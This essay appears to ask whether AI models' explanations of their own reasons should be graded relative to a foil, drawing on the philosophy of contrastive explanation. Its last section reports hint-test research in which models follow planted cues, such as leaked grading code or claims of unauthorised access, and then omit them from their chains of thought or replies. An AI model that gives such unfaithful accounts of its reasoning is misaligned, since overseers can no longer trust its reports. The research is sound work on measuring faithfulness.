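# Should AI models' reports of their own reasons be judged contrastively?

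## What does it mean to judge a model's stated reasons against alternatives?

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" Philosophers often introduce the idea with the American bank robber Willie Sutton. Asked why he robs banks, Sutton replies that banks are where the money is. That is a good answer if the question is why he robs banks rather than candy stores. But the person asking presumably wanted to know why he robs at all rather than earning an honest living, and the reply doesn't explain that.

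The story is apocryphal. According to Evolving Thoughts' *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, who brought it into the literature on explanation in 1981, has a priest ask Sutton the question, while other versions have reporters or jailers ask it. Sutton denied ever giving the answer. LINGUIST List's *I rob banks because that's where the money is*, a post on a linguists' mailing list, reproduces the passage of his 1976 memoir in which he credits the line to "some enterprising reporter" and gives his own answer, that he robbed banks because he enjoyed it. That answer addresses why he robbed banks rather than not robbing at all.

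In "why P rather than Q?", P is the fact, or what happened, and Q is the foil, the alternative the questioner compares it with. The fact and all its foils together form the contrast class. On Bas van Fraassen's account, which Miller (2018) summarises in *Contrastive Explanation*, anyone who asks a why-question assumes that the fact is true and that every other member of the contrast class is false. Sutton's case has one fact and any number of foils. Sober's examples in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* include robbing candy stores, painting the banks pink, and Sue robbing the banks instead of Willie. The right answer often changes with the foil. Sutton may have picked the bank over the candy store because it held more money, and over the bar because bar owners keep weapons and will use them. Besch and Gerstenberg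 (2026) point out in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* that people seldom say which foil they have in mind, so listeners have to work it out from context.

Miller applies the point to AI using the example of a program that classifies pictures of animals. The program correctly labels a picture of a crow, and someone asks why. An answer that points to the beak, feathers, wings and feet sounds reasonable. But if the person wanted to know why the program chose "crow" rather than "magpie", a useful answer would mention something that separates the two birds, such as the magpie's white colouring, since magpies have beaks and feathers too. The first answer may still be true, in that those features did push the program towards "crow". Someone testing the program's explanations could therefore accept it as an answer to "Why crow?" but reject it as an answer to "Why crow rather than magpie?"

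### Self-reports, faithfulness and plausibility

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain their own outputs in ordinary prose. A self-report is any statement by a model about why it answered or acted as it did. Some self-reports come before the answer. Many models first write step-by-step text, which researchers call a chain of thought, and then give an answer that builds on it. Other self-reports come afterwards, when a user asks the model to explain an answer it has already given. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) calls these two arrangements "explain-then-predict" and "predict-then-explain". The order matters because a chain of thought can help cause the answer, but an explanation written afterwards cannot. A chain of thought seldom contains a sentence like "I chose this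 because". It looks like the working for a problem, and people take its steps to be the model's reasons.

Faithfulness is agreement between a self-report and what actually produced the output, while plausibility is how convincing the report sounds. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) explains that a report can have one without the other. A model can get a question wrong and faithfully describe the reasoning that led to the error, or give a persuasive account that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues worry most about persuasive but unfaithful accounts, and cite experiments in which people often found models' explanations convincing even when the answers were wrong.

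An unfaithful report may be incomplete, naming only real influences but leaving another one out, or it may name something that played no part. Psychologists call it confabulation when a speaker gives a false account without knowing it is false, and writers on AI have adopted the term.

Researchers can't look up which factors produced a model's answer, so they rely on indirect measures. In a hint test, they add a cue that favours one answer and check whether a model swayed by the cue mentions it. Other researchers measure counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a self-report lets an observer predict the model's outputs on altered inputs. These measures rest on different assumptions and their results can differ across tasks and models, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, treats validating faithfulness as an open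 problem.

A weakness in the Counterfactual Test, an early measure of whether explanations are faithful, shows why contrast might matter. Researchers insert a word into a question, and when this changes the model's answer, they count the explanation as unfaithful if it leaves out the word. Siegel and colleagues note that a model could get a perfect score by copying out the entire question as its explanation, since the copy would contain every word that made a difference. They instead score the correlation between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. A model now scores well only if its explanations mention influential words more often than words that made no difference. This is a step towards asking what made the difference between one answer and another, although the researchers never tell the model which other answer they are comparing with.

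### Which kind of reason a self-report gives

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason, which a slightly extended version of one of its examples can illustrate. A man vacuums his house early in the morning. The house needs it, and he will have no time later. Those are normative reasons, because they count in favour of vacuuming. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which he actually acts. He may know that he will have no time later and still be vacuuming because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. If he also slept badly and woke up spiteful, the bad night is only an explanatory reason, because it helps to explain his behaviour but neither favours vacuuming nor figures in his thinking.

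Suppose a man vacuums early, and when his neighbour complains, he says that he has no time later. That is a good reason for vacuuming early, but it is not the reason he acted on. Similarly, a plausible but unfaithful self-report from a model gives a reason that could justify its output but did not produce it.

The example also contains an implicit contrast. The encyclopedia suggests that when someone vacuums early for the respectable reasons, "the house needs it today" and "I won't be able to do it later" arguably combine into a single reason. But the two parts answer different questions, though the encyclopedia doesn't say so. The dirt explains why he vacuums rather than leaving the house as it is, and the lack of time later explains why he does it early rather than in the evening.

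Do models have motivating reasons at all? In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) observes that there are obviously reasons why a robot behaves as it does, which people can find in its programming and surroundings. But he leaves open whether robots act in light of considerations that they take to favour what they do. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) raises a related question for anyone trying to build explainable AI, which is whether to model its explanations on people's motivating reasons or their explanatory ones.

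Philosophers disagree about how much agency language models have. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully characterise what language models do, and that their apparent intentions are derivative. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes other sceptics, who say that current systems act in accordance with reasons but never for them. *Against Coercion* (2026) sets a lower bar, requiring only weak reasons-responsiveness. In at least some alternative situation, an agent must be able to recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and to act on it. Current models arguably do this to some degree. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, find strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but regard it as unsettled whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires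 require.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers describes models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, without first settling whether they have real ones. He defines quasi-belief the way interpretivists, who attribute beliefs based on patterns of behaviour, define belief itself. But as Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers stipulates this definition and does not claim that it captures real belief.

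A similarly thin notion of a reason is enough to make self-reports true or false. In this sense, a consideration is a model's motivating reason when it appears in the model's input or earlier text and shifts the output in the direction it supports. If a user mentions that her dinner guests are vegetarian, and the model suggests lasagna where it would otherwise have suggested duck, the guests' diet is the model's reason. By contrast, Herrewijnen and colleagues mention a case in which deleting a comma from a question changes the model's answer. The comma affects the answer but doesn't support any answer over another, so it is an explanatory reason, like the bad night's sleep. Even Keshet could accept this usage, since it requires only that outputs depend on inputs in a certain pattern and doesn't imply that the model is conscious or responsible.

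### Three theses about alternatives

Writers who say that reasons or explanations are contrastive may be making any of three claims. The claims need separate names because evidence for one may not support the others.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* defines a contrastive theory of a concept as one on which the concept applies, or fails to apply, only relative to a set of alternatives. Contrastivism about reasons makes this claim about reasons themselves. In the article's example, you are cooking for vegetarians. Their diet gives you a reason to choose vegetable lasagna over roast duck, but no reason to choose it over mushroom risotto. This is stronger than the uncontroversial claim that what you should cook depends on what is available, because contrastivists hold that the guests' diet favours lasagna in the first comparison and not in the second even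 when all three dishes are available. Many of them hold that the relevant alternatives come from the question under discussion, which is the spoken or implied question that an utterance answers. However, the dinner example concerns normative reasons, while self-reports purport to give motivating reasons, and a contrastivist needs a further argument to cover those as well.

Contrastive understanding is the thesis that people ask for reasons, and interpret the reasons they hear, relative to alternatives. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example of Elmo, who drank the water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but explaining why he chose water over tea takes a different reason, such as that he hates tea. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of more than 250 papers in philosophy,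 psychology and cognitive science, gathers evidence that people select causes by looking at the difference between what happened and the alternative, or foil. Because the thesis concerns how people use explanations, it could be true even if reasons themselves were not relative to anything.

Contrastive scoring is a recommendation that people who evaluate AI systems state the foil before they grade a self-report, and then grade the report as an answer to that contrast. The explanation that mentioned a beak and feathers could then pass for "crow rather than cat" and fail for "crow rather than magpie". A score would be incomplete without a stated foil.

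Contrastive scoring could be right even if contrastivism about reasons is wrong. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive, and thinks that traditional theories could handle the contrast anyway. Even if he is right on both counts, an evaluator might still want a stated foil because it makes a vague question definite. Sober similarly defines when something explains why one thing happened rather than another, but expressly declines to assume that all explanations are contrastive. On his definition, X explains why E is true rather than A if X, E and not-A are all true, X adequately describes what caused E and what caused A not to happen, and X makes E more probable than A. If the beak supports the labels "crow" and "magpie" equally, it fails the last condition. An evaluator can apply this test without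 taking a position on the nature of reasons.

Contrastivism about reasons also doesn't settle how to score a model's stated reasons. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the example of Mr Jones, who opened the window because he was hot. That explanation is useless to someone who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioner instead, since the heat would explain that choice equally well. But an auditor who wants to know everything that moved Mr Jones would still want to hear about the heat, and a score based on the contrast with the air conditioner would give no credit for mentioning it. Contrastivists could agree with the auditor for some purposes.

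Two searches of arXiv, where AI researchers commonly post their papers, found nobody who defends contrastive scoring for AI models under the name of contrastivism, though someone may have made the case elsewhere or in other words. Miller's 2018 paper already gives a formal model of contrastive explanation for AI programs, and Besch and Gerstenberg list several recent projects that prompt or train language models to contrast one answer with another. Those projects use contrast to get better explanations or answers from a model, but leave open how to grade models' accounts of themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues want evaluators to go beyond faithfulness and plausibility, but the standard they add is actionability, meaning how far an explanation helps people make informed decisions.

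The nearest thing to contrastive scoring is an experiment in Rastogi (2026), *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Models chose among several candidates and named something missing from the profile of one they had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing item and asked again. If its absence was really why the model rejected that candidate, adding it should tend to change the choice. The results were mixed. The test is contrastive because each stated reason concerns a particular rival, so the foil is recorded before grading starts. Rastogi applies the test only to this kind of self-report and does not propose it as a standard for others.

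## Why do many philosophers hold that reasons are relative to alternatives?

When people explain a choice, they seldom name the option they turned down, though Rastogi's models had to. In 1972 the philosopher Fred Dretske described a case in which the truth of an explanation seems to depend on that unnamed option. Roche and Roche retell it in *Dretske on self-knowledge and contrastive focus*, which interprets his later theory of self-knowledge. Clyde is a bachelor who wants to go on living like one. He learns that he will inherit a great deal of money if he marries by thirty. He finds Bertha, an archaeologist who spends eleven months of every year directing excavations abroad, and marries her.

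Dretske holds that the truth of "The reason Clyde married Bertha was to qualify for the inheritance" depends on which word is stressed. He counts the sentence as true if the stress is on "married", because Clyde married for the money. He counts it as false if the stress is on "Bertha", because any wife would have secured the money and Clyde picked Bertha because she would hardly ever be at home.

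Dretske thinks that stressing a word in "Clyde married Bertha" changes the meaning only when the sentence is part of a longer phrase, such as "the reason Clyde married Bertha was". Such a reason, he says, justifies or explains only the stressed part of the action, which he calls the contrastive focus. Advice works the same way. Suppose Alex tells Clyde to accept $30,000 for his vintage car because the price is so good, but the buyer, Schultz, skips town and his cheque bounces. Alex advised Clyde to sell to Schultz for *$30,000*, but he didn't advise him to sell to *Schultz*.

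Clyde's case is the closest philosophical model of a self-report because it concerns the considerations on which a person acted. Most of the standard examples in this literature concern what someone should do or why a physical event happened. Suppose Clyde says, "I married Bertha for the inheritance." That is a frank answer to a friend who wonders why a confirmed bachelor got married, but the wrong answer to a friend who asks what he saw in Bertha. Readers of written text, including a chatbot's explanation, can't hear which word is stressed, so they have to recover the contrast from the question.

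To discover that the inheritance had nothing to do with Clyde's choice of *Bertha*, a tester must compare her with another possible wife, such as a librarian who never leaves town, and ask what favoured one over the other. Checking Clyde's statement only by taking away the inheritance wouldn't show this. He would stay single, so the money would seem to be his reason for marrying Bertha.

Roche and Roche say only that Dretske's examples have some force, and they grant his conclusion for the sake of argument. Someone could reply that the sentence about Clyde is true wherever the stress falls, and is merely misleading when the stress is on "Bertha". On that view, alternatives affect what is worth saying but not what is true. So the case is good evidence that people hear reports of motives contrastively, but weaker evidence about what reasons are.

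### How a foil changes the answer

Philosophers of science reached a similar idea by studying why-questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question. Van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) takes this example from discussions by Bengt Hansson and others and builds a theory of why-questions on it.

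On his theory, a why-question has three parts: a topic P, which is the fact to be explained, a contrast class X, which contains P and its alternatives, and a relevance relation R, which determines what can count as an answer. A direct answer has the form "P rather than the rest of X, because A", where A is relevant in the way R specifies. It means that P and A are true and the other members of X are false. The quality of a direct answer depends on how likely A is to be true, how strongly A favours P over the other members of X, and whether another answer is better.

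The choice of alternative can determine whether a why-question has an answer. Paresis is a brain disease that some people with untreated syphilis develop. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it and her other sons don't, his syphilis is a good answer. But suppose everyone at his country club has untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he alone among the members has paresis. In van Fraassen's view, that question has no answer.

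The relevance relation matters as much for self-reports. Someone asks van Fraassen why he got up at seven. Van Fraassen can say that the milkman's clatter woke him if the questioner wants the events that led up to it, but if the questioner wants a motive, he would say "No reason, really", because he got up from force of habit and could have stayed in bed. The clatter is an explanatory reason but not a motivating one. An evaluator who states a foil has therefore fixed only part of the question, since "Why seven rather than eight?" could still be a request for either kind of reason.

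Defining when an answer favours the fact over its foils is harder. Hansson proposed that an answer is good if, given that answer, the fact is more probable than the average member of the contrast class. Van Fraassen objects that people who take vitamin C for a cold nearly always recover, so on this definition vitamin C would explain their recovery even if it had no effect on colds. Sober's definition avoids this problem by also requiring the explanation to describe what caused the outcome.

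In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis gives contrast a smaller role. He argues that to explain an event is to provide information about its causal history, which is always too large to tell in full. A contrastive question is one way for the questioner to request a particular part of that history, namely whatever is in the event's actual history but would not have been in the history of the alternative.

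His examples concern his own motives. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains doesn't explain why he chose Melbourne over the other cities, because it would have helped bring him to any of them. Likewise, Clyde's desire for the money doesn't explain his choice, since it would have led him just as surely to the librarian.

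Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, found a flaw in this account. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation still helped to cause his trip to Monash, and it would not have helped to cause a trip to Oxford, so it meets Lewis's condition. Yet it doesn't explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Changing the account to refer to kinds of cause instead of particular causes would rule out this bad explanation, because an invitation of some sort would also have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. But the change would also rule out the good explanation we have when only Monash invites him. Assuming he goes only where people invite him, he would still have needed an invitation to go to Oxford.

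Lipton instead proposes a difference condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. The Monash invitation explains the choice of Monash over Oxford only if Oxford didn't send one too. He models the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't to find what differs.

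He admits that the condition needs work. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that doesn't help explain why he didn't go to Oxford, so the account must specify which absences count. It must also cover cases with no second instance to inspect, such as mercury rising in a thermometer rather than falling. And it needs a rule for cases with several differences, some of which may favor opposite outcomes.

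The disagreement between Lewis and Lipton could change how an evaluator grades a self-report. Suppose a model recommends one job applicant over another and says that it chose her for her ten years of experience, but her rival also has ten years. Her experience may well have helped to cause the recommendation, and it would not have helped to cause a recommendation of the rival, so the explanation meets Lewis's condition. It fails Lipton's because the rival has the same amount of experience. An evaluator who wants to know what separated the two applicants should use Lipton's condition.

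According to Lipton, asking why something happened often amounts to asking how the past would have differed if it hadn't. There are usually too many possibilities, so people ask contrastive questions, in which a foil narrows them down. He imagines a driver whose car is belching black smoke and who is given a complete set of conditions sufficient for the smoke. Many of those conditions also keep the engine running, so removing one might only disable the car. An explanation of why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* is much more likely to identify what needs fixing.

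Chance events are also difficult to explain contrastively. Lewis holds that we can explain a chance event because it has a causal history. But we can never explain why a chance process produced one outcome rather than another, whatever the odds, because the history would have been the same either way. Language models usually pick each piece of text by a weighted random draw. If a model had a 70% chance of suggesting lasagna and a 30% chance of suggesting risotto, then on Lewis's view nothing explains why it suggested lasagna rather than risotto on this occasion. Sober's definition is less strict, because an explanation only has to make the fact more probable than the foil, not guarantee it. An evaluator could also avoid the problem by asking why the model was more likely to suggest lasagna, rather than why it did so this time.

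### Must every explanation have a foil?

Van Fraassen and Garfinkel think that every why-question has a contrast class, even if nobody mentions it. Lewis disagrees, since he accepts plain why-questions alongside contrastive ones. Other philosophers go further and argue that contrastive explanations are plain explanations in another form.

Someone who asks "Why P?" could always be asking "Why P rather than not-P?" David-Hillel Ruben dismissed the longer question as a "tedious pleonasm", as Gijsbers (2017) reports in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*. The contrast with not-P rules nothing out, so a contrastivist who relies on it makes the theory trivial. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, describes a different objection from Michael Strevens, who argues that the longer question requires more than the short one because the answer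 must also explain why not-P failed to occur. Ruben's objection seems stronger, because for not-P to fail to occur is just for P to occur.

Some questions also seem to have no foil. Following Paul Humphreys, the philosopher P. Markwick suggests that someone could want to know why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it didn't burn red. Gijsbers thinks a contrastivist can handle this easily, since green contrasts with the other colours. He then tries a harder example, asking why there is a green flame here and rejecting every contrast a contrastivist might offer, whether another colour, another green object or no flame. He thinks this question makes sense, but that a full answer would have to include everything that made a difference to there being a green flame, which is far more than people normally want to know.

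Opponents of contrastivism still have to explain what contrastive questions mean. One simple proposal is that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining why P happened and why Q didn't. Lipton gives a counterexample, which Gijsbers discusses at length. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If the simple proposal were right, the contrastive explanation would include the plain one, so it could never be easier to give.

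Christopher Hitchcock's analysis can account for this example. He says that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P on the assumption that one or the other happened. Given that Lipton saw one of the two plays, his preference is enough to explain why he saw that one rather than the other. Shan doubts that this helps the opponents much, because an explanation that assumes a limited set of possibilities looks contrastive even if it isn't called that.

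Gijsbers concludes that the dispute is merely verbal. A full explanation of P would list everything that made a difference to it, and a contrastive explanation is a fragment of that list. Nobody can supply the whole list. Once both sides accept this, they disagree only about which of the two should be called an "explanation". Shan replies that if this is right, the distinction between contrastive and non-contrastive explanation may not be worth keeping, since nobody ever gives a truly non-contrastive explanation and real explanations involve several contrasts at once. He suggests that philosophers may need a theory of why explanations are relative that doesn't use contrasts.

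The fragments also may not combine into a full account. Van Fraassen borrows an example in which several experts explain a fatal crash. A civic planner blames the tall shrubbery at the turning, and a carriage-builder blames defective brakes. The planner holds the brakes fixed and imagines different shrubbery, while the carriage-builder does the reverse. Van Fraassen says nobody can do both at once. Gijsbers could answer that a full account would record both findings and what each expert held fixed.

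The points on which the two sides agree matter more for grading self-reports. If every explanation is partial, a grader can't mark a report down just for leaving something out. The grader needs a principle for deciding what the report should have included, and a foil provides one. But other principles are possible. Lewis notes that people also limit their questions by subject, as when they ask why, "in economic terms", America has no significant socialist party.

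### Reasons for one option out of several

Contrastivists about normative reasons extend the use of contrasts from explanations to what counts in favour of an action. In an example from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a friend's birthday gives you a reason to make her a chocolate cake rather than nothing, but not rather than a lemon cake. If the birthday simply favours baking a chocolate cake, it is odd that the reason disappears when lemon cake is the alternative. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that reasons always favour one thing rather than another.

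Snedegar, in *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons*, agrees with the conclusion but thinks this argument doesn't establish it. An opponent can explain the same claims without making reasons relative to alternatives, by translating "a reason for A rather than B" as "a reason for A, and not a reason for B". The birthday is a reason to bake a chocolate cake and isn't a reason to bake nothing, so on this translation it is a reason to bake a chocolate cake rather than no cake. It is also a reason to bake a lemon cake, so it isn't a reason to bake a chocolate cake rather than a lemon one.

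His stronger argument uses three options. Suppose you have to get to a campus twenty miles away and don't want to wear yourself out. The distance is a reason to drive rather than cycle, and also a reason to cycle rather than run. The opponent's translation leads to a contradiction here, because the comparison with driving implies that the distance is not a reason to cycle, while the comparison with running implies that it is.

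The opponent might instead translate the contrastive claim as "a reason for A, and a reason against B". The distance would then be both a reason to cycle and a reason not to. Snedegar accepts that a single fact can count both for and against an action when the agent has two aims. If you love dancing but get headaches, loud music might be both a reason to go to a bar and a reason to stay away. But the campus example involves only one aim, avoiding exhaustion, and it is hard to see how one aim could make the same fact count both for and against cycling.

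Snedegar instead gives every claim about reasons the form "R is a reason for A out of the set Q". The distance is a reason to cycle out of the set {cycle, run}, but not out of the set {drive, cycle}. When a speaker doesn't mention alternatives, the context supplies them.

An opponent could reply to this argument that the distance is a stronger reason to drive than to cycle, and a stronger reason to cycle than to run, which gives the right result in each comparison. Snedegar objects that "rather than" normally means something like "and not", as in "I want pizza rather than salad", so the opponent has to invent a special meaning for it. That is a reasonable point about English, but it is weak support for a conclusion about reasons. Snedegar distinguishes shallow contrastivism, on which talk of reasons compares options but each option also has some independent degree of support, from deep contrastivism,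 on which there is no such independent support. He prefers the deep version but doesn't try to establish it in this paper.

A separate argument starts from the view, held by many philosophers, that we have a reason to do something when doing it would promote an objective, such as satisfying a desire or realising a value. This leaves open what the action should be compared with. In *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, Snedegar (2013) uses a case in which Debbie can press button A, B or C. A or B would give her what she wants, but C would not. She presses A, and would otherwise have pressed B. If a reason to press A requires A to do better than whatever she would have done instead, she had no reason to press it. Yet she clearly had a reason to press A rather than C. The puzzle disappears once the alternatives are specified. This argument doesn't depend on the meaning of "rather than" in the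 way the campus argument does.

### Carrying a reason from one comparison to another

If reasons are relative to sets of alternatives, it is unclear what a reason in one comparison implies about another. Snedegar, who defends this view, considers that a serious problem for it. Someone who wants to get fit has a reason to jog to a café rather than walk, and to walk rather than drive. It should follow that they have a reason to jog rather than drive. Similarly, if Bill's high blood pressure is a reason for him to order fish out of {fish, pork, beef}, he shouldn't have to work out again whether it is a reason to order fish once the pork has run out. But if reasons relative to different sets are independent, nothing guarantees either result.

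His solution is to tie the sets together through the objectives that reasons serve. He offers two definitions:

- R is a reason *for* A out of Q if there is some objective that A promotes better than every other option in Q does, and R explains why.
- R is a reason *against* A out of Q if there is some objective that another option in Q promotes better than A does, and R explains why.

An objective ranks the options in an order that doesn't depend on which ones we compare. If jogging does more for fitness than walking, and walking does more than driving, then jogging does more than driving. If fish is the best of three dishes for Bill's health, it is still the best when one of the others is removed, so a reason *for* an option carries over to any smaller set that contains it. If fish is healthier than beef, it still is when a salad is added to the menu, so a reason *against* an option carries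 over to larger sets.

Sets of alternatives can also divide the same possibilities more or less finely. Having no holiday left is a reason to go to work rather than stay home and clean or stay home and watch television, so it is a reason to go to work rather than stay home. The reverse inference, from the coarser set to the finer one, can fail. Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review an important book, but if she accepts the job she probably won't write the review. Her habit of procrastinating is a reason to decline when the alternatives are {decline, accept}, but not when they are {decline, accept and write, accept and don't write}, because accepting and writing would be best.

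When options tie, the definitions have a consequence that Snedegar concedes is a little counterintuitive. If chocolate and lemon cakes are equally good ways to celebrate a birthday, the birthday is not a reason to bake a chocolate cake out of {chocolate, lemon, no cake}. He replies that the objective still counts against the worst option and gives a reason to choose one of the tied options over it.

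Lillehammer (2017), reviewing Snedegar's later book *Contrastive Reasons*, raises a more basic worry. Lillehammer argues that Snedegar never settles what objectives are, and that it isn't clear we can identify them without already knowing the relevant alternatives and reasons. If we can't, the rankings don't provide the independent basis that the inferences need. Lillehammer also questions whether promotion covers every reason, since some seem to involve respecting people or principles. Snedegar replies that actions can also do better or worse at respecting a value, which would yield the same kind of ranking.

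Only some of these inferences work for explanations of what someone actually did. If Bertha's absences explain why Clyde picked her over both the librarian and a baker, they explain why he picked her over the librarian. But the chain from jogging to driving has no direct counterpart. A counterpart would need an explanation of why Clyde picked the librarian over the baker, but he picked neither. An evaluator would have to ask what he would have done if Bertha had been unavailable, and answering that may need a new test.

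Snedegar also warns against confusing a change in the comparison with a change in the circumstances. Suppose colour A looks brighter than colour B only when colour C is nearby. Someone choosing the brightest colour can leave C out of the comparison while it is still in view, and A will still look brighter than B. Removing C from view would change how A and B look. Likewise, deleting an option from a language model's prompt changes the model's input and may change how it treats the remaining options. A tester therefore can't assume that an explanation of a choice among three options will also fit a rerun with only two.

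### From reasons that favour to reasons that move

The birthday cake and bicycle examples illustrate normative reasons, but self-reports concern motivating reasons. Connecting the two would require an account of how reasons relate to explanation, which Lillehammer observes that Snedegar does not explore.

An agent who acts on a motivating reason treats it as favouring the action. If favouring always involves alternatives, treating something as favouring an action should involve them too, so motivating reasons may also be relative to alternatives. This fits the case of Clyde, who treats Bertha's absences as favouring her over other women.

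The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Andrew Jordan's objection to contrastivism that people do some things whole-heartedly. A good owner, for example, takes her sick pet to the vet without considering any alternative. The encyclopedia replies that the alternatives need not come from the owner's own thoughts, since whoever is talking about her reasons can supply them. This reply may work for normative reasons, but it is less convincing for motives, which depend on what went on in the owner's mind. If no alternative occurred to her, it is hard to say that she treated the pet's illness as favouring the vet *over* something else.

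The other argument is that stating someone's motive explains why she acted, and an explanation can have a foil that she never thought about. The pet's illness explains why the owner went to the vet rather than to work, even if work never crossed her mind. But the contrast may belong only to the explanation. An opponent can say that the illness was her reason regardless of the alternative, and that the foil only determines whether the illness is worth mentioning. This returns to the dispute that Gijsbers thinks is verbal.

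Preferences are the clearest case of motives that are contrastive in themselves. Lipton's preference for contemporary plays ranks one kind of play above another, so it can favour something only by comparison. Thirst, however, can move someone to drink without ranking water against tea. So some motivating reasons inherently involve alternatives, but it doesn't follow that they all do.

On the thin notion, a model's motivating reason is a consideration that shifts the output in the direction it supports. This notion falls somewhere in between. A shift is always from one thing to another. If the guests' diet moves a model from duck to lasagna, it makes the difference between those two dishes, but it may make none between lasagna and risotto. Yet we can also truly say that the diet influenced the answer, without mentioning any alternative. So contrastivism about motivating reasons remains unproven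 even on this thin notion, though contrastive scoring doesn't depend on it.

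## Is a chain of thought unfaithful when it omits the hint that changed the answer?

The best-known evidence that models misreport their reasons comes from hint tests. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the hint changed its answer, and they count the chain of thought as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint.

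Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established the design of these tests in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they put several solved questions before the real one, with the options ordered so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. Cues like this cut accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. In their chains of thought, the models justified the wrong answers on other grounds, for example by exploiting an ambiguity in the question, and didn't mention the pattern. Even *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a blog post critical of how people use this research, accepts that the experiment rules out the simple view that the question affects the answer only through the chain.

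Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used exam questions from two standard benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, and six kinds of hint:

- a user who suggests an answer
- an earlier turn in the conversation in which the model appears to have given that answer already
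- a black square beside the right option in a series of solved examples, and beside the suggested option in the real question
- metadata that lists the answer
- leaked grading code that accepts only one answer
- a message announcing that the model has gained unauthorised access to a system, followed by the answer.

According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

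In a hint test, the foil is the answer the model gives without the hint. Suppose a model answers A without the hint and B with it. Since the hint is the only thing the researchers changed, any good answer to "Why B rather than A?" should mention it. But the researchers ask the model only which option is right, and its chain of thought is its work on that question.

### What newer models do

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using more explicit versions of the six hints, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from a stolen answer key, 53.9%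 of those that cited a professor, and 35.5% of those that said the model had chosen the same answer before.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. He suggests that his more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model may explain the difference. When he replaced Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge with a combination of keyword rules and three other judges, the overall rate for the same chains rose from 69.7% to 82.6%.

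Young also compared the chains with the replies that models then write for the user. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. The search can't establish that, because it also counts chains that mention a professor only to disagree with her. And when a user asks only about biology, leaving the hint out of the reply isn't obviously suppression.

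Some of the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models have said that hint tests no longer work, because recent Claude models seldom follow the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post about a project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. The project gave the six hints from Chen and colleagues to 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and every model still followed hints to some extent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped deferring to a user's opinion, but it followed the black-squares hint to a wrong answer on 24% of eligible questions. The GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them, but OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, so the hints may appear more often in the full reasoning.

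The post also reports that all 30 models were more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was right, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from models that solved the problem on the second attempt without needing the hint. The gap fell to 19 points after the project dropped every question that a model ever got right without help. One possible explanation for the remaining gap is that a correct answer usually has a good argument behind it, which the chain can cite to explain why the model chose that answer over the others, while for a wrong answer there may be little to cite except the hint.

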